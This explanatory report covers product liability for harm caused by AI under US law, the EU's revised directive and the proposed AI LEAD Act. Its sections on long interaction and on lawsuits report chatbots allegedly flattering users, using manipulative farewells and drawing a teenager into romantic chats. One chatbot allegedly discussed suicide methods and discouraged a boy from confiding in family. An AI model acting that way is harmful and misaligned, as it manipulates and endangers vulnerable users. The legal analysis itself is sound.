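# Product liability for harm caused by AI

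## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a product?

Product liability is the part of civil law that makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes. Courts and legislatures developed it in the twentieth century for physical goods such as bottles, cars and power saws. More recently, claimants in the United States have used it to sue companies that build chatbots, and lawmakers in Europe and America have debated how far it should cover artificial intelligence (AI). The answer determines what an injured person has to prove and which injuries a company can expect to pay for.

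Product liability is part of tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The two main aims of tort law are to compensate victims and to deter harm, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. The main liability rules serve both aims to different extents. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* observes that, even in theory, none of them reliably produces the best behaviour from both injurers and victims.

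### What a claimant must prove

A claimant who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her loss. Under the best-known definition of reasonable care, from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless if he fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI by counting content filters and human oversight as the burden.

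Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* traces the idea to a 1940s case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which a judge remarked that consumers no longer had the means or skill to check products for themselves. The modern American rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law that courts often follow. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that under this rule, anyone in the business of selling products is liable for harm that a defective one causes. Someone who sells a used car to a neighbour is not in that business, so they are liable only for negligence. A claimant relying on the rule must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm.

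The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and it counts as a defect even if the maker took all possible care. A design defect is in the design itself, so every copy has it. The third kind is a failure to warn, where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A few activities carry a fuller form of strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. A company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage even if it did everything right and the explosive had no defect. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) sets out the two conditions that American courts apply to such abnormally dangerous activities. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes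 reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The second condition excludes driving, and it may exclude a gas network run by a single company, because the pipes are everywhere. Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, considers this condition a mistake that advisers to the first Restatement invented in 1938. English law has no equivalent condition. Its rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and depends mainly on whether the risk was unusually high.

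Common usage would be an obstacle for most claims about AI. ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026). Training the most capable models is easier to call uncommon because few companies do it, which matters in the debate over catastrophic harm.

### Why liability for a design is "strict" mostly in name

A cracked bottle is defective no matter how careful the bottler was, because it departs from its intended design. When a product matches its design, a court needs a standard for judging the design itself. Most American courts use the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost.

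Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement as its official reporters, explain its wording in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). By their account, American courts had judged designs by a fault-based standard for thirty years, while most of them called it strict liability. The reporters feared that courts attached to the old phrase would reject an open change. So they put the essence of Hand's formula into the rule, with the alternative design as the precaution, and used the words "negligence" and "fault" only in the comments. They have an interest in showing that their rule prevailed, but Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also say that the design inquiry can resemble negligence.

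Product liability still differs from negligence in some ways. A shop that sells a badly designed product can be liable for the manufacturer's design even if the shop was not careless. A small minority of courts also judge a design by what is known by the time of trial, so a company can be liable for a risk that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product.

Under the rival consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. A minority of states use it in some form. Twerski and Henderson object that jurors would rely on their own experience and decide cases on whim. The test appeals to someone suing an AI company because, in its pure form, it does not require her to show an alternative design. But it may not help her, because people have few settled expectations of a technology this new, and a jury could decide that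 anyone who uses a chatbot expects it to make mistakes.

Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the product with a safer version of the same kind of product. Twerski and Henderson report that American courts have never held a whole category of products defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits. A claimant can therefore argue that a companion chatbot should have ended a conversation about suicide, but she would need a legislature to ban the sale of companion chatbots altogether.

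### A safeguard worth $2 million

Suppose the developer of an AI system (the company that builds it) could add a safeguard that costs $2 million a year and cuts the expected harm to other people from $8 million to $3 million. Under Hand's formula, the developer is negligent if it leaves the safeguard out, because the $5 million of expected harm it would prevent is more than its $2 million cost.

| Rule | Developer's cost without the safeguard | Developer's cost with it | Loss left with victims after the developer's cheaper choice |
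|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | $8 million |
| Negligence | up to $8 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Full strict liability | $8 million | $5 million | $0 |

Both liability rules lead the developer to add the safeguard, but they differ on whether it pays for the remaining $3 million of harm. Under negligence it doesn't, because it has taken reasonable care. Under full strict liability it does, so it also has a reason to deploy the system less. If a deployment earns $4 million a year before safeguard and liability costs, the developer clears $2 million under negligence and goes ahead. Under strict liability it loses $1 million, so it will shrink the deployment, drop it or raise the price.

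The reasoning comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which compares the two rules mathematically and uses taxis as an example. Under negligence, careful drivers aren't liable for the injuries they still cause to pedestrians, so fares leave out the cost of those injuries and people take too many rides. Strict liability adds that cost to the fare. The argument assumes that the price captures the benefit of the activity. If users of an AI system gain far more than they pay for it, strict liability could drive a service worth keeping off the market.

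In a design-defect claim, the developer's liability is the same as in the negligence row of the table. If the developer has added the safeguard and no other worthwhile one exists, the victims cannot show a reasonable alternative design, so they bear the $3 million loss.

The analysis changes when the victims are the company's own customers. Customers who understand the risk take it into account when deciding how much to use the product, so a negligence rule leads to the right amount of use. Customers who underestimate the risk use the product too much. Strict liability corrects for this because they are compensated whatever they believed, but Shavell notes that the correction fails for losses that money cannot compensate for, such as death. The most serious chatbot cases involve losses of this kind.

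The 1980 model also assumes that courts can tell whether a defendant took due care, but often they cannot. In the 2018 article, Shavell imagines a construction firm that keeps an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. Strict liability would still give the firm a reason to replace the crane. A developer that saves money on safety testing may be in the same position, since an outsider would struggle to show which further tests a careful company would have run.

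### Product, service or information

Product liability requires a product, and American law long tied that word to tangible things. The lawyers Berbari and Laws point out that Tennessee's statute covers "any tangible object or goods produced" and Ohio's refers to tangible personal property. Courts routinely dismissed claims over software because they did not consider it a product. They also excluded words, pictures and information from product liability. Henson (2026) reviews this history in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*. The Restatement also excludes services, but its reporters acknowledged in a note, quoted in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, that numerous commentators wanted software to count as a product.

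The legal definition of a product is changing. The EU's revised product liability directive expressly covers software, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

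Someone who sues over a service must usually prove negligence. The product liability test for defective design is close to negligence, so classifying an AI system as a product makes less difference than one might expect from the debate over it. The main practical benefits to claimants are that they may be able to sue every seller in the supply chain, and that the trial focuses on the system itself, so they have less need to show what particular engineers did or knew.

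One argument for treating an AI system as a product is that the reasons for product liability apply to it. A developer designs the system, markets it and distributes it to millions of people who have little ability to inspect it. Gabison and Xian argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and that users often can neither recognise a fault in an AI system nor repair it. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero applies the doctrine to chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, arguing that companies design them to hold attention and foster dependency, and that claims over design and warnings address those choices directly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the old doctrines on other grounds, preferring to have courts extend general rules case by case rather than have legislatures write special rules for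 a technology they cannot predict.

Gabison and Xian also give two reasons to hesitate. Providers cannot foresee every way customers will use a system, so they cannot measure the risk they face. And AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, resemble hired workers more closely as their autonomy grows, so negligence combined with the kind of liability employers bear for their staff may suit them better.

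### Finding the defect in a trained model

A claimant who establishes that an AI system is a product must still show what is wrong with it, which is harder. A chatbot runs on a model with billions of numerical parameters, which a training process has adjusted to fit its data, so no programmer wrote the harmful sentence. Hilbert gives the example of a user who asks a health chatbot a neutral question and receives dangerous misinformation. The model's tendency to invent facts and the decision to offer it for medical use both contributed, but the error cannot be traced to a particular parameter or setting. It is also not obviously a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model has the same parameters.

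Hilbert's solution is to base the claim on the model's design rather than on a single output. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The company chooses the die's shape but not how it lands, and a court can consider whether another shape would have produced fewer dangerous results. This answers the question of defect well but helps less with causation. Suppose that eight people suffer equal injuries without the safeguard in the example above, that three would have suffered them with it, and that nothing distinguishes one case from another. Each victim can show a five-in-eight chance that the safeguard would have spared her, which meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the safeguard would instead have prevented only three of the eight injuries, worth $3 million, it would still have justified its $2 million cost, but each victim's chance would be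 three in eight, and all eight could lose.

Better evidence about the individual case would solve this problem, but it is hard to get. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed the defendant would hand over documentation, training data and logs, and still found serious obstacles for an expert trying to prove fault or defect. The systems learn statistical associations instead of causes, their workings are opaque, they respond unpredictably to unfamiliar conditions, and some keep learning after sale. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. Chatbot cases are somewhat easier in one respect, because a transcript can show exactly what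 the system produced, though not why it did so.

Updates also complicate the Restatement's requirement that a product be defective at the time of sale or distribution, because a developer can alter a chatbot long after a user signs up. The deployer, the company that puts the system to use, may add its own instructions or remove filters, and the user's prompts also affect the output. Hilbert would shift some of the developer's liability to anyone further down the chain who removes its safeguards.

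The supply chain for an AI system can be long. One company may supply the training data, a second build the base model, a third adapt it and a fourth run the app. The victim may not know who did what, and each defendant has an incentive to blame the others.

### Harm from long interaction

Some injuries build up over months of conversation. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the harm of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, to the cumulative effect of replies, which hardens a false belief even though each reply may be defensible. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about emotional dependence. It cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues of more than 391,000 messages, in which chatbots behaved sycophantically in over 70 per cent of their replies. The users in that sample had all had bad outcomes, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary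 use. It also cites a formal model by Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion despite being warned. If real users behave like the user in the model, a claim for failure to warn is unlikely to succeed, because a warning would not have prevented the harm.

In *The Law of Attachment*, Clare Huntington, a family law scholar at Columbia, describes AI companionship as a new kind of relationship. She thinks regulating AI as only a product or only a service is the wrong starting point, and she proposes rules drawn from family law's safeguards against abuse and unequal power. For instance, regulators might check whether a user can easily leave.

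Product liability can cover some of this, because a pattern may itself be a design choice. The same article reports a study of 1,200 chatbot farewells, in which the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his team found emotionally manipulative tactics in more than a third. A claimant could argue that a chatbot that simply says goodbye is a reasonable alternative design. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) proposes that courts search the conversation log for the point at which a system drifted away from anything the user had asked for, and hold the developer strictly liable if the design lacked a check against such drift. This test suits a chatbot that changes course better than one that agrees with its user throughout, where the harmful pattern is exactly what the user seemed to want.

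Proving a defect may not be enough to win a claim. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) explains that tort law offers fewer remedies for purely emotional harm. A user claiming for such harm would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe distress and behaved intolerably. A user who withdraws from friends and becomes depressed, but suffers no bodily injury, may have no claim whether or not a court treats the AI system as a product.

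## What can a person harmed by AI claim under EU law?

In the European Union, a chatbot user who becomes depressed without any bodily injury may soon have a product liability claim, provided doctors recognise the condition as an illness. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the Revised Directive, makes this change and replaces a directive of 1985. According to its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, the old rules left it unclear whether new technologies such as AI were products. Injured people also struggled to win compensation because claims were restricted and evidence was hard to gather.

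Member states must put the Revised Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. As first published, it covered products marketed after 9 December, while the 1985 directive continued to cover products marketed before that day, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December itself. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by making the new rules apply to products marketed after 8 December. As of 6 December 2026, the new rules do not yet cover any product.

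### Products and defendants

In an invented case, a company sells an app that uses AI to calculate insulin doses for people with diabetes. The app goes on sale in January 2027, and in June the company sends users an update. A week later the app calculates a dose for one patient that is four times her usual one. She injects it, loses consciousness and spends ten days in hospital.

An AI app is a product under the Revised Directive, because Article 4(1) expressly includes software. Under Recital 13, AI developers count as manufacturers, and software is covered whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. A free app also qualifies if a business supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, however, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice might argue that the harm came from information and not from software. This argument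 looks weak because Recital 13 names AI systems as software, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code in a public repository is not liable for it, but a company that builds the code into its own product is. A company that gives away an AI model to attract customers to its paid services probably cannot rely on the exemption, because free supply can still be commercial under Article 4(7).

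The patient can sue the developer under Article 8. If the app runs on another company's model and that model made the app defective, she can also sue the model's developer, and under Article 12 she can recover the whole sum from either. If the developer is based outside the EU, the importer and the developer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A shop or online marketplace normally becomes liable only if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. These rules spare her much of the work of tracing a fault through the supply chain. But a deployer is not liable under them merely because it uses a product. If a hospital had chosen the app for her, she would have to sue it under other national law and would usually have to prove fault.

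If the app had gone on sale in 2025, her claim would depend on whether the update substantially modified it. Under recital 40, a substantial modification counts as a new release of the product, whether it comes from an update or from the system's continued learning. Product safety rules determine which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. A routine bug fix would leave the app under the 1985 directive.

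### Losses that count

Only human beings can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6 of the Revised Directive:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The patient can therefore recover her medical costs and lost earnings. National law determines whether she can also recover money for pain and suffering. Psychological harm counts only if it affects a person's general health and is serious enough that it could require treatment, so distress after an upsetting conversation would not qualify. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that property damage of any amount now counts.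 Someone who loses family photographs can claim the cost of restoring them, but has no material loss if a free backup exists.

### When an AI system is defective

Under Article 7 of the Revised Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public is entitled to expect, not what the claimant personally expected. The standard resembles the American consumer expectations test, and the claimant does not have to present a safer alternative design. A safer later version does not by itself make the earlier product defective.

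Recital 30 allows for especially high safety expectations of products such as life-sustaining medical devices, and there is a good case for treating a dosing app similarly. What the public may expect of a general-purpose chatbot is less clear. The developer could not avoid liability by warning users to check every dose with a doctor, since warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

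The court must also consider how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Poor cybersecurity can also be a defect, and a hacker's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

EU law judges whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer's control, whereas the American Restatement uses the time of sale. A developer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so it can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply one needed to maintain safety. If the patient had carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the overdose, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

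### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The developer holds most of the evidence, and many European courts have had little power to make a defendant hand it over. Article 9 of the Revised Directive requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also order a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

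Article 10 adds several rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
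| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Suppose the patient has her hospital records and a screenshot of the recommended dose. These make her claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to produce its test results for the update and the app's logs. If the developer withholds them, the court presumes that the app was defective. The developer may still try to prove otherwise, but the records it withheld would probably be its best evidence.

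She must also connect the defect to her injury. Medical evidence may be enough, because doctors know what an insulin overdose does. She could invoke the presumption that a defect caused damage typical of it, but this applies only where the defect has been "established", and the text does not specify whether a presumed defect qualifies.

Even if the developer had disclosed everything, she might have faced thousands of pages about a model that nobody could fully explain. The presumption for excessive difficulty is meant for such cases, and recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify it. She would not have to explain how the system works, but she would have to show that a defect was likely. The directive does not define "likely", although the recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. The presumption could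 help a victim with a five-in-eight chance that a missing safeguard caused her injury in a country with such a demanding standard, but a victim with a three-in-eight chance would probably still lose.

The presumption for breach of safety rules was meant to cover breaches of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety. A court could presume a defect if a developer breached the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as automatic logging, but in 2026 the EU delayed those requirements. Until they apply, a developer cannot breach them, so on the wording of Article 10(2)(b) a claimant must rely on another safety law. The patient may be able to use the rules on medical devices. The delay matters more for a person injured by an AI system that no specific safety law covers, though a court could still consider the postponed requirements as evidence of the safety people may expect.

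### The state-of-knowledge defence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) of the Revised Directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, so the dosing app's developer cannot use it. The developer also cannot rely on its terms of service, because no contract can limit its liability towards the injured person.

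The developer's remaining option is the state-of-knowledge defence in Article 11(1)(e), also called the development risk defence. The developer must prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time was not enough to discover the defect, so its own ignorance is no excuse. Under Recital 52, this test covers the whole period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that still updates its product has to keep up with new research.

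In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone lists this defence among the gaps in the directive because it leaves some victims to rely on national tort law. The size of the gap for AI depends on how specifically courts describe the defect. Researchers have long known that language models invent facts, but it may be impossible to predict that a particular update will misread a particular patient's data. The defence will rarely succeed if general knowledge of the weakness is enough to defeat it, but it could succeed often if the developer only has to show that the specific fault was undiscoverable. The recital on unexpected behaviour favours the victim, but recitals do not bind courts as articles do. The dosing app's developer would struggle on either view, because it can hardly prove that testing would have missed the fault while withholding its test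 results.

Member states may drop the defence within limits. Finland's draft law omits it. Freeman and colleagues found in August 2026 that Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had chosen to keep it. The patient's case could therefore depend on where she lives.

Small developers complain instead that one serious injury could ruin them. National law cannot cap their liability to victims. Article 12(2) gives some relief to a small company whose software becomes part of another company's product, because the two can agree that the larger one will not reclaim the compensation it pays. This does not help a start-up that sells its own app. Freeman and colleagues also report that the German and Slovak draft laws omit the provision. The German government omitted it because it considers existing contract law sufficient.

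### Which countries are ready

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve other member states had draft legislation and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany and Sweden have since advanced bills. The Bundestag scheduled a vote on Germany's bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the government's bill on 19 November, but its proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the EU deadline (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Delay matters because a directive works through national law, so someone injured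 in a country that has not adopted the new rules cannot simply enforce them against a company.

National laws will also differ. The directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the requirement that a claimant face "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

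### The rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applications, and the system gives women lower scores because of biased training data. The employer rejects a qualified woman, who loses the salary she would have earned.

A person who loses salary because of a biased AI system, but suffers no injury, property damage or data loss, has no claim under the Revised Directive, even if the developer admits the bias. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and Article 6 does not include it. Recital 24 states that neither pure economic loss nor discrimination should trigger liability by itself. The employer is also a deployer, not a manufacturer.

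She can still bring a claim under equality law or national tort law, since the directive leaves both intact, and this is the usual reply to the criticism. But in a fault-based tort claim, she would have to show what the developer or employer did wrong and how it affected the system's output, without the directive's help in obtaining evidence.

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* for fault-based claims on 28 September 2022, alongside the revision of the product liability rules. It could apply to any damage that national law recognised, including discrimination, and businesses could claim as well as individuals.

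It would have helped the applicant in two ways. First, a court could have ordered the developer or the employer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, a category that includes recruitment tools under the AI Act. She could have asked for this order before suing, if she had a plausible claim and the company had refused her request for the evidence. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

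Second, the proposal would have made causation easier to prove. If she proved that the developer was at fault for using poor training data, and it was reasonably likely that this fault influenced her low score, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the score. The developer could have rebutted this presumption, and she would still have had to prove that she lost the job because of the score.

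Even the proposal might not have helped a rejected job applicant, because Recital 15 excluded cases in which a person made the decision and the AI system only gave advice. An employer could have argued that this exclusion applied because a recruiter had glanced at the scores before rejecting everyone near the bottom. Frattone considers this a serious weakness, since people often follow automated recommendations without checking them. She suggests that courts could have avoided it by drawing on a European Court of Justice ruling on credit scores and treating a decision as the AI system's when its advice had substantially shaped the outcome.

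### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

The proposal was already a compromise. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation thought this disproportionate. The Commission chose the lighter rules on evidence and promised to reconsider strict liability later.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the official reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and a promise to assess whether a new proposal or another approach was needed. This was shortly after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks that American pressure may have contributed, but that the proposal's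 prospects were already poor.

Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposed AI Liability Directive, called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He warned that 27 different national systems would suffocate European start-ups and benefit only the largest technology companies (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued instead that the directive itself would have led to fragmented rules (IPWatchdog, 2025, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*).

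Each has a point. The proposal set only a minimum, so countries could have kept rules more favourable to claimants, and it left the definition of fault to national law. Companies would therefore still have needed lawyers in each country. But a common minimum would have narrowed the differences between countries. Without one, a victim's access to evidence in a fault-based claim depends more on where the harm occurs. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. The Commission had estimated that its preferred approach would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, but it made this forecast in support of its own proposal.

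Many members of Parliament disagreed with Voss. In May 2025, the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion calling the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee's lead member on the proposal, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, argued that new legislation would harm business and that the EU should first see how the Revised Directive worked, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Waiting makes sense for injuries like the patient's, which the Revised Directive covers, but we will learn little about the job applicant's problem that way because the directive doesn't cover claims like hers.

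The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. That December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of Parliament were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

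## Do American courts and lawmakers treat AI as a product?

Unlike the EU's Revised Directive, no US federal statute declares software a product. Judges therefore decide the question case by case, mostly under state law, and members of Congress disagree about whether to settle it by statute. The best-known ruling so far came in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

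Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and he grew attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he withdrew from the people around him while the chatbot drew him into romantic and sexual conversations. He killed himself in February 2024, shortly after the chatbot urged him to "come home". That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

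The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. She also let a claim proceed that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The UIC Law Library cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products.

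Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Courts had rejected earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on songs and games, and the company wanted the same protection for its chatbots' words. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

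The free-speech defence may do better in another court. People read a chatbot's replies as language, and a right to receive information does not obviously depend on a human having written it. Garcia's best answer was that a design claim need not suppress any idea, since an age check leaves adults free to read whatever they like. Her complaint about romantic conversations with a child is harder to classify as design or content, because the company chose to build characters that behave this way, but the harm came through what the characters wrote. Developers train their models to favour some replies over others, so a good lawyer can present almost any complaint about content as one about design.

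The ruling resolves little. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the law could give her a remedy. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. Her decision does not bind other courts, and as a federal judge applying Florida law she had to predict how Florida's courts would rule. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

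### The lawsuits that followed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and they claim negligence and defective design. OpenAI replied that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, some from families of people who had died and others from users who described delusions and breakdowns. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his adult son into a delusion that ended in suicide. Google said that Gemini had identified itself as AI and referred the son to a crisis line.

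The companies' responses raise two issues that the settlement in Garcia left unresolved. When a user ignores the terms of service, a court must decide whether the developer should have foreseen it, and developers can easily foresee that some users will be teenagers in distress. Repeated referrals to a helpline help the defence more than a breach of the terms does, unless the chatbot also sent messages in the same conversations that undermined those referrals.

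State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight other state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A state that sues over misleading safety claims can avoid much of the argument over whether AI is a product, because consumer protection law also covers services.

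As of 6 December 2026, no verdict or appeal ruling appears to have settled whether AI counts as a product. In October, Eastland still found few precedents on who pays when AI agents cause harm or how careful developers must be (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill (S. 2937) from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would class AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue in federal court. It defines an AI system as any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using algorithmic or computational methods. That definition covers route planners as well as chatbots, and arguably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

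The bill addresses the difficulty of finding a defect in a trained model. Its definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, and any unexpected skills or behaviours that emerge in the system. So a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had designed the harmful behaviour.

The bill also covers more kinds of harm than the EU's Revised Directive. It includes financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, as well as death, physical injury and property damage. The job applicant who lost a salary because of a biased screening system has no claim under the directive but might have one under this bill.

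A claimant could sue a developer by any of four legal routes. Each would require her to show that the failure more likely than not caused her harm.

| Route | What she must prove | Must she prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design | Yes |
| Warnings | The developer did not take reasonable care over instructions or warnings | Yes |
| Express warranty | The system did not match a specific statement or promise by the developer | No |
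| Defective condition | When sold or distributed, the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

The defective-condition route applies even if the developer took "all possible care", but it may be less strict than it looks. The bill's design route normally requires a claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under the risk-utility test. The bill never defines a "defective condition", so a claimant could argue that the defective-condition route lets her challenge a bad design without proving carelessness or an alternative. The developer would answer that this reading makes the design route pointless. If courts agreed with the developer, strict liability would mainly cover faults in individual copies, which are rare in software.

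Two rules would make design defects easier to prove. A court could infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A system that broke an applicable safety law would count as defective, whereas the EU only presumes a defect and lets the defendant prove otherwise. A developer would not have to warn of obvious risks, but the court would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

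Deployers would face less liability than developers. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. Otherwise it would pay only in the developer's place, for example when the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and it could then try to recover the money from the developer. A hospital that used a dosing app as intended would normally be dismissed from the case, but a patient could still collect damages from the hospital if the start-up that made the app had become insolvent.

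Contracts with deployers and terms of service could not waive a claimant's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This might make clauses that force users into private arbitration unenforceable. The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could all sue. Companies are not on that list, so as drafted an injured business may have no right to sue, even though the heading of the developer section refers to "harm to business or consumer".

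Claimants would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit began afterwards. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections.

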